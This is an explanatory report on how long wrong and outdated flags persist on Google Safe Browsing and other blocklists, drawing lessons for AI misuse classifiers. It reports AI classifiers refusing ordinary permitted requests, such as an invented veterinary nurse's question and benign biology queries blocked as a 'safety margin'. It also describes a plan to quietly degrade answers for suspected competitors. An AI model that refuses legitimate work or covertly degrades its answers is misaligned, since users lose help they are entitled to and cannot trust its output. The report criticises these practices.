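# How long AI misuse flags should last: evidence from harmless websites on Google Safe Browsing

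## What does it mean for a wrong flag to persist?

Google Safe Browsing keeps lists of dangerous web addresses and lets browsers and other software check an address against them before opening a page. A list of addresses that software blocks or warns about is called a *blocklist*. Google launched the service in 2005 to counter phishing, in which a page imitates a bank or webmail service to collect passwords. Google extended it to malware in 2006 and, in 2014, to "unwanted software", meaning programs that look helpful but then change a user's settings. According to Google's *Making the world's information safely accessible*, the service reaches more than five billion devices.

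Companies that offer AI models to the public run a newer kind of filter, called a *misuse classifier*. This is a model that reads a request, a conversation or an account's whole activity and estimates whether someone is using the AI for a forbidden purpose, such as writing malware or making a weapon.

Safe Browsing and AI misuse classifiers both produce *flags*. A flag is a recorded judgement that an address, a piece of content or an account is dangerous, together with the consequences of that judgement. Some flags are wrong, and the harm they do depends on how long they last as well as how often they occur. If Google or an AI company corrects an error within the hour, hardly anyone notices, but an error that lasts three months can drive away a shop's customers or keep a scientist from using a tool. Safe Browsing has two decades of history with such errors and AI misuse classifiers only a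 few years, so Safe Browsing is a natural place to look for evidence on how long errors last and what ends them.

### From detection to removal

Google compiles its Safe Browsing lists using automatic algorithms and user feedback, and it acknowledges that they may include safe sites by mistake. Suppose a choir has a website, choir.example, where members log in to download sheet music. The login page looks enough like a well-known webmail login that an algorithm classes it as phishing, and Google adds an entry for it.

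The entry can cover more than one page. It consists of the end of a host name and the beginning of a path, so it may match only the login page, everything in the members' folder, or all of choir.example. A broad entry can wrongly flag many harmless pages. In March 2013, by Google's account, its scanners found malware on subdomains at several hosting providers, and Google mistakenly listed the providers themselves. It corrected the mistake within a day.

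Browsers do not store the listed address as text. Google runs it through SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 32-byte fingerprint called a hash, and the copy of the list on a user's device normally holds only the first four bytes of each hash. Google's *Local List Mode* sets out what happens when somebody then visits a page:

1. The browser works out the host-and-path combinations under which the address could appear on the list, hashes each one and takes the first four bytes.
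2. It looks for those bytes in its stored copy of the list. If it finds no match, the page opens.
3. If it finds a match, it sends the four bytes to Google, which returns the full hashes that begin with them, the type of threat and an expiry time.
4. The browser compares the full hashes, and only a complete match produces a warning.

The last comparison is necessary because four bytes allow only about 4.3 billion values, so the hash of an unrelated address can start with the same four bytes as a listed one. With that check, a wrong warning nearly always comes from a wrong judgement about a page rather than a hash collision. The browser may reuse Google's answer until it expires, so a warning can continue briefly after Google removes the entry.

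Chrome changed this routine in March 2024. Google (2024) explained that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, while the list on a user's device refreshed only every 30 to 60 minutes. Chrome now checks with Google's server in real time about any address not on a stored list of probably harmless sites. The query goes through a separate company's server so that Google never learns who sent it. For the choir, this means a mistaken entry can start turning visitors away almost as soon as Google makes it.

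Visitors see a full-page warning, such as "Deceptive site ahead", instead of the choir's login page. Other programs may react differently. Google's *Real Time Mode* suggests that they move a message to the spam folder or ask the user for an extra confirmation. Google also uses the lists in its search results, Gmail and its advertising business.

*Delisting*, the removal of an entry, can happen without the choir doing anything, because Google has rescanned listed sites automatically since 2008. Otherwise the choir can use Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, to see what Google found, then fix it and request a review. The review takes from a few days to a few weeks, according to Google's *Security issues report*. Google also has a form for reporting a page it has misclassified.

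A single Safe Browsing entry takes effect almost everywhere because so many browsers use the same lists. *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro, 2019), a study of dangerous links on Twitter, names Chrome, Safari, Firefox, Opera and Vivaldi. In the third quarter of 2026, Chrome carried 68.6 percent of human web traffic and Safari 17.8 percent, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare. Firefox adds about 3.7 percent, for a total of roughly 90 percent. The main exception is Microsoft's Edge, at 6.9 percent, which relies on Microsoft's own service, SmartScreen, according to Slight Future's *Browser-Based Fraud Protection in Alternate Browsers*.

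The 90 percent figure is a little high, because users can switch the warnings off and, according to Apple's *Safari & Privacy*, Safari also consults Apple and may consult the Chinese company Tencent for users in mainland China and Hong Kong. Still, the choir cannot get around a listing by asking its members to try another popular browser. It also cannot appeal to each browser maker separately. Mozilla's *How does built-in Phishing and Malware Protection work?* directs owners of sites that Firefox blocks as phishing to a form that Google provides.

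### What a misuse classifier does, and what can last

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic uses to guard against biological misuse of its model Claude Fable 5. They are smaller AI systems that check for requests in restricted areas of biology and for harmful output. Staff write rules on what to allow and what to block, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on the examples. When the classifier flags something, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model that is less capable in biology.

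Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it reasoned that missing a weapons request could be catastrophic, while blocking a student would only annoy them. In August 2026, it retrained the classifier that flags these questions on narrower rules. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85 percent. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin.

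A classifier of this sort scores each request afresh instead of checking it against a list of forbidden addresses, so it is less obvious what it would mean for one of its errors to persist. Four different things can persist after an error. Ruth, an invented veterinary nurse, has a worried owner on the phone and asks an AI assistant how much antifreeze will kill a cat. The classifier scores her question as a request for help with poisoning, and the assistant refuses to answer.

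Ruth will probably get the same refusal if she asks again tomorrow. Nobody has put her on a list, but the classifier gives the same words much the same score whichever nurse sends them. An error of this kind lasts until the company changes the classifier, which can happen quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" moved its writer from Fable 5 to a weaker model, but got a normal answer a short time later.

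Refusals can also recur for reasons the user has trouble seeing. The checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A user who switches back to Fable 5 after a block may trigger another because the original request is still in the conversation. If Ruth keeps a toxicology handout attached to her work, the handout could trigger refusals of questions unrelated to poison.

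A restriction on her account would also last. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* explains that the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, and lift them after a period with few or no violations. That is a sensible probation for someone who really was misusing the system, but it works less well if the earlier "violations" were errors. Because Ruth's job has not changed, a more sensitive filter will flag more of her questions, and each new flag could count against lifting the restriction.

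A ban shuts Ruth out altogether until the company reverses it. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations, sign-up from an unsupported country and breaches of the terms of service as grounds for a ban, and offers an appeal form. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold, which restricts even members whose own accounts are in good standing, much as happened to a hosting company's customers in 2013.

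The least visible of the four is the stored record. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The scores may remain even after Anthropic lifts a ban they led to. The record affects Ruth only when a person or program takes it into account. That could happen when Anthropic considers a warning or account termination. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company then investigates patterns of violations, and a pattern consists of earlier flags.

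### Terms for errors and delays

A *false positive* is a flag on something that was harmless when it was flagged, such as the choir's login page or Ruth's question. AI companies may use a narrower definition. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the area it is meant to cover, and it deliberately includes virology, toxicology and drug design in that area. By that definition, turning away a vaccine researcher whose work is harmless is not a false positive, though it is under the definition used here. A company's published error rate can therefore be lower than the share of harmless users it turns away.

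A *stale flag* was correct when issued but remains after the danger has gone. Suppose a hacker plants a fake bank page on the choir's site on 3 June and Google lists the site the same day. The choir deletes the page on 5 June, but the entry stays until 19 June, so the warning is wrong for the last 14 of those 16 days. Ruth would have a stale flag if a thief took over her account and got it flagged by using it to write phishing emails, and the flag remained after she recovered the account.

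Stale flags matter a good deal on the web because much of what Google lists as malware sits on hijacked sites. Bell and colleagues report that in one week of September 2017, Google identified 5,981 newly compromised websites and only 335 built for attack. Owners who clean up a hijacked site have good reason to want the warning removed. The entry for a phishing page that vanishes after ten minutes goes stale almost at once, but usually nobody is left who would want it removed.

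*Dwell time* is how long an entry stays on a list, whether or not it is right. In the June case it is 16 days. Dwell time is fairly easy to measure from outside, but it doesn't measure error, because a page that is still dangerous after 150 days belongs on the list. Bell and colleagues suggested that the addresses they saw listed for at least 150 days might include false positives. Identifying those would require looking at the pages themselves.

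The dwell time of a false positive includes a *discovery lag*, from the wrong flag to the first complaint about it, and a *review lag*, from the complaint to a decision. Suppose Google lists the choir's login page on 1 March. The treasurer hears of it on 20 March, when a singer phones, and asks for a review that day. Google decides on 27 March and removes the entry at once. The discovery lag is 19 days and the review lag is 7, so the dwell time is 26 days. Reviewing the complaint twice as fast would have shortened it by only three or four days. If nobody complains, the entry stays until a rescan or an expiry date removes it.

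For Ruth, the proportions depend on what the company shows her. She would see a refusal within seconds and could complain straight away, but she might never notice a hidden restriction while it lasted. Anthropic came close to creating one in June 2026, when it announced that Fable 5 would give subtly worse answers, without notice, to people who seemed to be developing competing AI models. After an outcry, it switched within days to a visible downgrade, Understanding AI reports.

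Two more terms apply mainly to AI misuse flags. The *overturn rate* is the share of appeals that reverse the original decision. The *retention period* is how long a company keeps a flag, or the data behind it, in a form that can still affect the person flagged.

### Why a small error rate still produces many wrong flags

Suppose a classifier examines one million harmless requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000. If it also examines 1,000 harmful requests and catches 90 percent of them, it adds 900 correct flags. Of the 1,900 flags, 53 percent are wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99.9 percent of the harmless requests. If there were only 100 harmful requests, it would make 90 correct flags, and 92 percent of all its flags would be wrong.

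In general, if a fraction *p* of all requests is harmful, the classifier catches a fraction *c* of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction *e* of the harmless ones, then

share of flags that are wrong = *e*(1 − *p*) / [*e*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

When *p* is tiny, the harmless traffic dominates the result even if *e* is tiny too. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

The real volumes are much larger than a million. *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024) reports that Safe Browsing assesses more than 10 billion web addresses and files a day and shows more than 3 million warnings. That is roughly three warnings for every 10,000 assessments, counting both correct and mistaken warnings, so Google's error rate per assessment is probably well below the 0.1 percent in the example. But if one warning in a hundred were mistaken, people would still see 30,000 mistaken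 warnings a day.

The errors are also not spread evenly across users. The 1,000 wrong flags in the example could go to 1,000 people who each get one, rephrase and carry on, or to 50 veterinary nurses who each get 20. The second pattern is more likely, because a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar text. It is also the pattern that leads to restrictions and bans.

The number of wrong flags in force at once depends on how long each one lasts as well as how often the classifier errs. If the million harmless items arrive every day and each wrong flag lasts 26 days, as the choir's did, about 26,000 wrong flags are in force at any moment. Shortening each flag to two days would reduce that number to 2,000. To achieve the same reduction through accuracy alone, the classifier would have to make one-thirteenth as many mistakes.

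## How long do entries stay on Google Safe Browsing, and how many are wrong?

Some entries stay on the list for months, and about half of Google's malware list was out of date when Google first rechecked it in 2008. The number of false positives is much less clear, because the researchers who timed the entries did not look at the listed pages.

### The 150-day finding

The 150-day figure comes from Bell and colleagues, who mainly studied how long dangerous links circulate on Twitter before Google lists them. In October and November 2017 they collected 182 million tweets containing links, using a free feed that supplies roughly 1 percent of such tweets. They followed each link through any redirects and checked every address along the way against a local copy of Google's list. One program checked the latest 3 million links, about a day's worth, every ten minutes. Another repeatedly checked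 the whole collection, taking several hours each time.

About 10,000 of the links appeared on the list at some point. Google listed many of them within six hours of the first tweet but took at least 20 days to list many others.

In a final experiment, the researchers measured how long links stayed on the list. Google does not publish when it adds an entry, so they counted from the first time their system found a link on the list to the last. If Google had listed a link before anyone tweeted it, they counted from when their own copy of the list received the entry. Longer stays were rarer than short ones, which they took to mean that Google removes links once the threat has passed. But when they stopped watching after 150 days, more than 1,000 links "for each category" were still on the list.

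Nobody knows how long those links stayed in total. A link that was still there on day 150 might have left on day 151 or remained for five years. Statisticians call such durations censored, and they can't calculate an average stay without guessing the missing part. They can still calculate a median if at least half of the links leave before observation ends, but Bell and colleagues published histograms rather than a median.

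It is also hard to tell what share of the links the 1,000 represent. The researchers sorted the links by month and by type of threat, where "social engineering" is Google's name for phishing and other deceptive pages:

| First tweeted in | Type of threat | Links listed at some point | Domains they belonged to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Social engineering | 4,912 | 397 |
| November 2017 | Social engineering | 2,495 | 268 |
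| October 2017 | Malware | 1,563 | 250 |
| November 2017 | Malware | 1,054 | 144 |

If "category" means each row, at least 95 percent of November's malware links were still on the list at the end, which doesn't fit well with the steady decline the researchers describe. If it means each type of threat, at least 38 percent of the malware links and 13 percent of the social engineering links were still on the list. The second reading seems more likely, but long stays were common under both.

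However, a single decision by Google can list many links, because one entry can cover a whole domain. Google listed 3,273 of October's social engineering links within a month of the first tweet, and 2,487 of those came from seven domains. Most of October's links took 18 to 26 days to reach the list, but when the researchers excluded those seven domains, most of the remaining links had taken less than six hours. They did not repeat this analysis for time on the list, so the links that lasted 150 days could belong to hundreds of websites or to a handful.

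The method also counts gaps between listings as time on the list. Suppose Google lists the choir's login page for a week in October, removes it, and lists it again for a week in February. Counting from the first sighting to the last gives about four months, although the warning was up for two weeks.

Bell and colleagues left the question of false positives for future work, and their evidence on it is mixed. Many of October's social engineering tweets advertised dubious health articles, apparently to earn money from adverts. One domain that appeared in both months was among the 100 most visited websites in the world, and the researchers guessed that a deceptive advert had compromised it. A dubious article about eye infections is not a phishing page, but an advert beside it that imitates a virus warning would meet Google's definition of social engineering.

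### The whole list in 2019

One of the three researchers later studied the whole list rather than a sample of tweeted links, fetching a new copy every five minutes for 75 days between March and June 2019. The list held about 1.6 million entries at a time. The median entry stayed for ten days, compared with five days on OpenPhish and two on PhishTank, which are much smaller lists of phishing pages. OpenPhish dropped most entries after five or seven days and kept none for more than 21. Google's list had no obvious limit on how long entries stayed, though a small rise in removals after 53 to 70 days may reflect a periodic clean-up.

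The median stay of ten days appears to cover only the entries that left the list. Of the 1.73 million entries in the study, 1.10 million, or 63 percent, did not leave during the 75 days. Since the list stayed at around 1.6 million entries throughout, most of these were probably there from the first day to the last.

A list can consist mostly of old entries even if many entries are removed quickly. Suppose Google adds 100 entries a day, of which 90 last one day and 10 last 200 days. At any moment the list then holds 90 short-lived entries and 2,000 long-lived ones. The short-lived entries are 90 percent of additions but only 4 percent of the list. If errors are even slightly more common among long-lived entries, most of the wrong warnings in force on a given day will be old.

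The 2019 study also confirmed that removed entries can return. More than 3,200 reappeared within a day of removal, about 1,000 more a day later, and a cluster of over 500 after 26 days. Google may have removed some of these too early, or attackers may have put their pages back. A harmless page could also return to the list if one scan clears it and a later one wrongly flags it again.

It is unclear how often entries return after leaving the list, because the study's counts conflict. The study lists about 1.4 million entries as added more than once, but only 633,000 as ever having left. Google keeps parallel lists for Windows, Linux, Mac and other platforms, so the study may have counted the same entry several times.

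One piece of evidence suggests that malware entries did not usually stay on the list for more than a year. In late 2017, Bell and colleagues found about a million distinct malware entries in their copy of the list. By spring 2019 there were only about 57,000 for desktop computers. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, and the drop could reflect a change in how Google classifies threats. But the list as a whole had also shrunk by about half, so much of what was on it in 2017 had been removed.

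### Google's own figures

Outside researchers can measure how long an entry lasts only from when they first see it. Google knows when it added each entry, and for some years it published figures on how long sites stayed on the list, along with a log explaining sudden changes.

At the start of 2008, the median hijacked site spent 90 days on the Safe Browsing list. In February, Google began rescanning these sites automatically, and the median fell to between 15 and 20 days. In May, it started rescanning the sites on its malware list too. It removed 115,000 that it found were no longer unsafe, which cut the list from more than 225,000 sites to 110,000.

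So about half of the malware list was wrong on the day Google first checked it systematically. This is the best evidence of long-lasting errors in Safe Browsing's history, but it is evidence that flags were out of date, not that they were wrong from the start. A rescan can establish only that a site is clean now. A scan in May would have given the same result for a site whose owner removed malware in March as for one that never had any. Some of the 115,000 may have been false positives from the start, but the figures don't show how many.

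Stale entries built up on the list despite rescanning. In January 2012, four years after the rescans began, Google started removing attack sites that had gone inactive, and it deleted more than 130,000 stale domains in the first round. Google also recorded a sharp rise in reinfections in May 2012, which it attributed to its periodic rescans. Hijacked sites had previously stayed on the list, so they could not return to it.

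The median stay for hijacked sites also started to rise in January 2012, from 20 days to 30. Google was not sure why, but suspected that attackers were using more advanced exploit kits, which are ready-made tools for infecting visitors' computers, and that website owners were finding it harder to locate and remove the malicious code. If so, the longer listings were correct, because the sites remained dangerous for longer.

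More errors can shorten the median time that entries stay on the malware list. In March 2013, Google mistakenly listed whole hosting providers and removed them within a day. The median fell, presumably because the mistaken entries all counted as very short stays. A shorter median therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the service is improving.

These medians are more than a decade old, and Google has stopped updating the public charts that might have provided newer figures. It stopped updating its malware charts in April 2020 and its weekly count of unsafe sites in February 2021. In March 2023 it said that two more charts, on weekly warnings and on how many days website owners take to respond, had ended in December 2022, and that it was working to restore the data.

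### Entries that outlive their pages

More recent evidence on stale entries comes from research on how long phishing pages stay online. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. A program visited each page every 30 minutes and saved a screenshot and the page's contents. The researchers counted a page as gone after three failed visits in a row.

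Half of the pages were gone within 5.46 hours, but the mean lifetime was 54 hours because a minority lasted much longer, up to 38 days. Safe Browsing listed only 18.4 percent of the addresses, or about 52,700. Lee and colleagues report that 84 percent of the listed pages were already gone when Google listed them. The other 16 percent stayed up for another 7.2 days on average.

By these figures, about 44,000 entries were already out of date when Google made them. The exact share is somewhat uncertain, because about 3 percent of all the pages came back online after the researchers had counted them as gone, and phishing sites often hide from automated visitors. It is also a little surprising that more listings didn't arrive in time, since Google took a median of 5.8 hours to list the pages it caught, and those pages stayed up for a median of 7.9 hours.

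Even so, the median time on the list from 2019, ten days, is about 44 times as long as the 5.46 hours that the median phishing page survived. The two figures come from different samples in different years, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. The typical phishing entry is probably stale for nearly all of its time on the list.

Most of these stale entries do no harm. Lee and colleagues studied why pages disappeared, using 90,356 domains that imitated the ten most common targets. In 67 percent of cases, the domain name no longer led to any server, so a warning about it affects nobody unless someone else later registers the name. In another 27 percent, the server still answered but the page was missing. This would happen if the choir deleted a fake bank page from its site, or if a hosting company removed one customer's page and kept the rest online. A leftover entry can hurt someone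 in those cases, especially if it covers more than the deleted page.

Keeping some entries after the page has gone can also be useful, because attackers evidently restore pages at times, and an entry that is still in place protects the next visitor straight away. Google would have to weigh that benefit against the harm to the site's current owner. That harm is zero for an abandoned domain but quite high for a working business, and dwell time doesn't distinguish between the two.

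### Direct checks for errors

Google has published little about its false positives. Provos (2012), in *Safe Browsing*, wrote on behalf of Google's security team that the service found about 9,500 new malicious websites a day and had produced "only a handful of false positives". He gave no rate and did not explain how Google counted them. Three months later, Google temporarily dropped one of its outside feeds of phishing addresses because of concerns about too many false positives. Google did not say how many wrong entries the feed had caused or how long they had stayed on the list.

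*Remedying Web Hijacking*, a study by Li, Ho and colleagues at Google and Berkeley, examined 760,935 hijacking incidents from July 2014 to June 2015, but its purpose was to measure how well notifications shorten a compromise, not to count false positives. A large security vendor's complaint records cover false positives, but only those that somebody reported.

The newest independent test of false alarms is the *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing lab. In November 2025, the lab opened 250 phishing addresses and 250 harmless ones in several browsers and security products. Chrome with Safe Browsing blocked 41 percent of the phishing pages and none of the harmless ones. It also had no false alarms in the lab's three earlier tests that year.

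If a test finds no errors in 250 pages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The general limit for a test with no errors in *n* attempts is about 3/*n*. If the other three tests were the same size, the limit for the whole year would be about 0.3 percent.

The web is so large that those limits are far too loose to show what share of entries are wrong. Suppose there are a billion harmless addresses and Google wrongly lists one in every 100,000. The lab would have to test about 100,000 harmless pages to expect a single false alarm, yet 10,000 entries would be wrong, or about 0.6 percent of a list of 1.6 million. The test does suggest that people don't often see mistaken warnings in ordinary browsing, but it was not designed to measure how many entries are mistaken or how old they are.

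Much of the other recent research looks at misses. *ReDence* (2026), a study of online scams, confirmed 4,042 malicious websites and found that Safe Browsing covered 16.3 percent of them. Coverage had reached 33.0 percent a week after the researchers reported the sites. Misses are easier to study than false positives because a researcher can start with pages known to be bad and look each one up. A study of false positives has to start from the list, which Google publishes only as hash fragments.

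The low coverage is only weak evidence that the listings are accurate. It fits a cautious policy, in which Google lists a page only when it is fairly sure, and so misses many scams but makes few mistakes. But a service can also miss most scams and still misjudge harmless pages that resemble scams it knows.

The remaining evidence comes from individual cases. Selin's *Google Safe Browsing incident* describes how Google flagged all of statichost.eu, a hosting company's domain, for about six hours on 25 September 2025. Visitors to any customer's site on that domain saw a warning or were blocked. Selin, the company's founder, did not object to Google flagging malicious content but thought it had flagged too broadly. The flags were false positives for customers who had done nothing wrong.

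This case ended in hours, and Google corrected its similar mistake of 2013 within a day. These two cases don't show that wrong entries are usually brief, because short errors that affect many sites are much more likely to become known than long errors that affect one small site. A hosting company notices immediately when all its customers' sites stop working, and it knows whom to contact. The treasurer of a choir might not hear about a warning on the choir's site for weeks, and probably wouldn't publish an incident report afterwards.

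### How to find the missing number

The studies that timed entries did not inspect the pages, and none of the tests on harmless pages measured how long an entry lasted. We therefore don't know what share of entries older than, say, 90 days were for pages that were harmless when Google listed them. A study could measure this share, although some of the obvious shortcuts would fail.

To tell whether an entry was wrong, researchers need to see the page as it was when Google listed it. They would have to collect a large and varied set of addresses, check them against the list every few minutes, and save a full copy of a page as soon as its address appeared. Looking at the pages behind the oldest entries today would repeat the limitation of the 2008 rescans, because a page that is clean now may have been dangerous when it was listed.

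The set would have to be very large, since 182 million tweets yielded only about 10,000 listed links. It should also include many small organisations' websites, which rarely appear in tweets. Web archives could fill some gaps with copies saved shortly before the sites were listed.

Next, people who do not know how long each entry lasted should sort the saved pages into three groups: harmless when listed, dangerous when listed but clean later, and dangerous throughout. To tell the second group from the third, the researchers would need to keep saving copies of each page for as long as its entry lasted. They would also need copies from several locations and types of device, because phishing sites often show harmless content to visitors who look like security researchers.

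Researchers measuring how long entries last should follow each one until Google removes it, or use statistical methods that allow for entries still on the list when the study ends. They should record gaps between sightings instead of counting all the time from the first to the last. They should also report results by website as well as by link, because a single mistaken entry for a news site could otherwise appear as 600 errors.

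Judging whether entries are wrong would be manageable. If 1 percent of long-lasting entries are false positives, a random sample of about 1,500 would be enough to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. Even without collecting new data, two people could examine the 250 domains behind Bell and colleagues' malware links from October 2017 in a week or so, if archived copies exist.

Google could do all this with much less work, since it knows every address on the list and the date and reason for each entry. It could give outside reviewers a random sample of 1,500 entries older than 90 days. The reviewers would also need whatever Google's scanner found on the day it made each entry, so this would work only if Google has kept that evidence.

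## Why do wrong listings last, and what do they cost?

Wrong listings seem to last mainly because the people who would object to them don't notice them. The best evidence comes from a different blocklist, which a large security company maintains for its customers' firewalls. Liu, Sun and colleagues analyzed six years of complaints about that list in *Indicator of Benignity*, presented in February 2026. They do not name the company, but most of them work at Palo Alto Networks, and they thank staff there for building the company's detectors and reviewing the complaints.

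The company flags whole domain names rather than single pages, and more than 65,000 organisations use its list. When the firewall blocks a domain, the customer can fill in a web form to complain, and a researcher at the company investigates by hand. Between 2019 and 2024, customers filed 123,491 complaints, and the company accepted 98 percent of them.

### Errors go unnoticed for months

Customers filed about 10 percent of the complaints within a week of the flag, 23 percent within 30 days and half within 120 days. One customer complained about an entry from 2015, which must have been at least three years old at the time.

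These delays are discovery lags. Liu and colleagues give no figures for the review lag, but it would have to be very long to matter as much.

After a long discovery lag, the person who complains may have only just encountered the block. A customer might first visit a camera shop's website on day 120, find that the firewall blocks it and complain within the hour. The shop is worse off, because it may have lost other visitors during those four months without knowing why. Its owner will rarely see the block, because it happens on other companies' networks. Only 8,034 of the complaints, or 6.5 percent, came from people who said they owned the domain.

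People probably discover Safe Browsing errors sooner, since a site owner who uses Chrome sees the same warning as everyone else. So 120 days is likely an overestimate for Safe Browsing. It is a better guide to flags that the people affected can't see.

The complaints also leave out errors that nobody reported. A customer who notices one may instead add the domain to an allowlist of addresses that the firewall always lets through, which fixes the error only for that organisation. Liu and colleagues argue that unreported errors mostly have little impact on users. This is plausible for customers, who would have complained if they really needed the site, but less so for site owners, who may never learn that the block exists.

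### Many of the flags were once correct

The company's reviewers reject a complaint if they have reliable evidence that the domain is malicious and the evidence still holds. They therefore also accept complaints about outdated flags, which Liu and colleagues count as false positives.

Stale flags seem to be common among the complaints. Most complaints about the company's own detections concerned domains it had flagged for malicious web pages, and most of those domains belonged to small businesses with weak security. Many of the businesses had been hacked and had cleaned up the hack before the complaint.

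Liu and colleagues don't say exactly how many accepted complaints involved hacked sites. Customers mentioned a clean-up in only about 2 percent of accepted complaints, but many of them wouldn't have known about the hack. The most common explanation, given in about 42,000 accepted complaints, was that the site's content was legitimate. Liu and colleagues report that the company had flagged most of the domains in that group because of a hack, so hacked sites account for at least 21,000 accepted complaints, or 17 percent of the total. The true share could be much higher.

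A fresh scan will usually clear a stale flag, because the page has changed, but it may not clear a false positive, because the page is the same and the scanner will probably make the same mistake again. If Google's scanner misclassifies the choir's login page as an imitation of a webmail service, rescanning the page every day won't help. Someone has to look at it, or Google has to change the scanner.

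### Most errors affect obscure sites

Over six years, 97.7 percent of the domain names in the complaints drew only one complaint. This is partly because the company stops blocking a name once it accepts a complaint, so nobody has a reason to complain again. Most of the names with repeated complaints belong to security-testing tools, which the company usually keeps blocking because attackers use them too.

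The 123,491 complaints concerned 113,738 separately registered domains, which is a better sign of how scattered the errors are. Weebly, which hosts other people's websites, was the one big exception, with 2,125 complaints about sites under its domain. No other domain had more than 146. Correcting one error therefore seldom corrects another, and reviewers can't save much work by grouping complaints.

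Security companies commonly try to prevent false positives with allowlists of popular sites. *DomainHarvester* (2024) explains that the companies assume popular sites are safe, and gives the example of Quad9, a service that blocks dangerous domains and is believed to use such a list. Such a list would protect a national newspaper's site, but the choir's site would not be popular enough to be on it.

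Liu and colleagues found that only about 38 percent of the domains in the complaints had ever appeared on any of four public lists of popular sites. This is an upper limit on how much the lists could help, because it counts even a domain that made a list for a single day. It also covers only further help, because the company already used lists like these and its customers never saw many of the errors that popularity could easily prevent.

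Longer lists would cover more of the harmless sites but also let more attackers through. About half of the domains in the complaints ranked below the top 5 million in Chrome's traffic data, and even lists of 1 million sites include many malicious ones.

### Looking for errors before anyone complains

For about 55 percent of the accepted complaints, Liu and colleagues could find web pages suggesting that the domain was harmless. So many errors last because nobody looks for the evidence, and not because the evidence is hard to find. The researchers built a tool, IOBHunter, to look for it automatically:

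1. The tool searches the web for the flagged domain.
2. A language model reads the results and keeps pages that link the domain to a legitimate company or app. It discards pages that anyone can write, such as social media profiles, because attackers could use them to vouch for themselves.
3. If one of the remaining pages is on a government website, the tool accepts it as proof. Otherwise, it searches for evidence about the page's own publisher, and continues for up to three rounds.

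For example, the company had wrongly flagged hillcrestfoods.com. The tool found two business directories that listed the domain as belonging to a real company. It then found evidence on the websites of California's attorney general and the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the directories were trustworthy.

The researchers tested the tool on old complaints for which there was some evidence of harmlessness on the web. Of these, 66,639 had been accepted and 669 rejected. The tool found trustworthy evidence for 68.4 percent of the accepted complaints (its recall). Of all the domains for which it found such evidence, 99.22 percent came from accepted complaints (its precision).

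That precision is not very impressive, because accepted complaints made up 99.0 percent of the test and a tool that approved every domain would have scored 99.0 percent. IOBHunter also approved 359 of the 669 domains in rejected complaints. Of these, 336 belonged to real organisations but were still dangerous after being hacked. The tool is good at determining whether a legitimate organisation owns a site, but legitimate ownership doesn't establish that the site is safe today.

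A live trial from March to May 2025 was more informative. The company flagged about 15.1 million registered domain names in that time. The researchers set aside those that matched known attack campaigns, which left about 1.07 million, and the tool found usable search results for only 16,033. It vouched for 6,571. When staff checked these by hand, they found:

| Result of the check | Domain names | Share |
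|---|---|---|
| The company had wrongly flagged a harmless site | 4,338 | 66% |
| A legitimate site, but hacked | 2,051 | 31% |
| The tool was wrong, mostly because the language model invented evidence | 182 | 3% |

The company corrected all 4,338 errors. By comparison, it accepted an average of about 3,400 complaints every two months between 2019 and 2024. This suggests that complaints reveal only some of the errors. However, the company may have flagged more domains in 2025 than in earlier years, and customers would eventually have reported some of the 4,338 errors.

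The trial also gives a minimum error rate of about one in 3,500 flagged names. The real rate is probably higher, because the tool can't help a site that few web pages mention. In the earlier test, it also missed more than 13,000 accepted complaints whose evidence was on social media, so it wouldn't help the choir if only the choir's own Facebook page mentioned its website.

Cost is not much of an obstacle for a large company. The cheapest language model the researchers tried cost $74 per million domains. Web searches cost far more, at $35 per thousand, but one search for each of the 1.07 million names would have cost only about $37,000.

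### Companies copy one another's errors

A wrong flag can also persist after it is corrected, because other companies may have copied it. Much of the copying happens through VirusTotal, a website that checks a file or web address with dozens of companies' scanners and shows all their verdicts.

The antivirus company Kaspersky tested this with files in about 2010. Its *On the way to better testing* describes how the company created 20 harmless files, made its own scanner flag ten of them and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files too. Kaspersky blamed product tests, because many testers treated a file as malicious if enough scanners flagged it. A company that correctly left the file alone then looked as if it had missed a threat.

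The experiment probably overstates how much companies copied. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), a competitor's response, pointed out that several of the companies flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky acknowledged that some scanners may have flagged files because their own rules were too aggressive. Kaspersky didn't report how many scanners flagged the other ten files, a count that would have shown how much of the agreement was coincidence.

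Scanners of web addresses also show signs of copying one another. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) found pairs of scanners whose verdicts followed the same course, with one always later than the other. For example, when Webroot and alphaMountain.ai both flagged a phishing address, Webroot always did so first. The slower scanner might be copying, or it might be working from the same evidence. Another scanner, G-Data, gave verdicts on phishing addresses that closely tracked those of Safe Browsing, so some of Google's errors may also appear under other companies' names.

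Safe Browsing can also pick up errors from others, because some of its phishing data comes from outside feeds. It dropped one of these feeds in 2012 over false positives. Google says it holds the feeds to strict standards.

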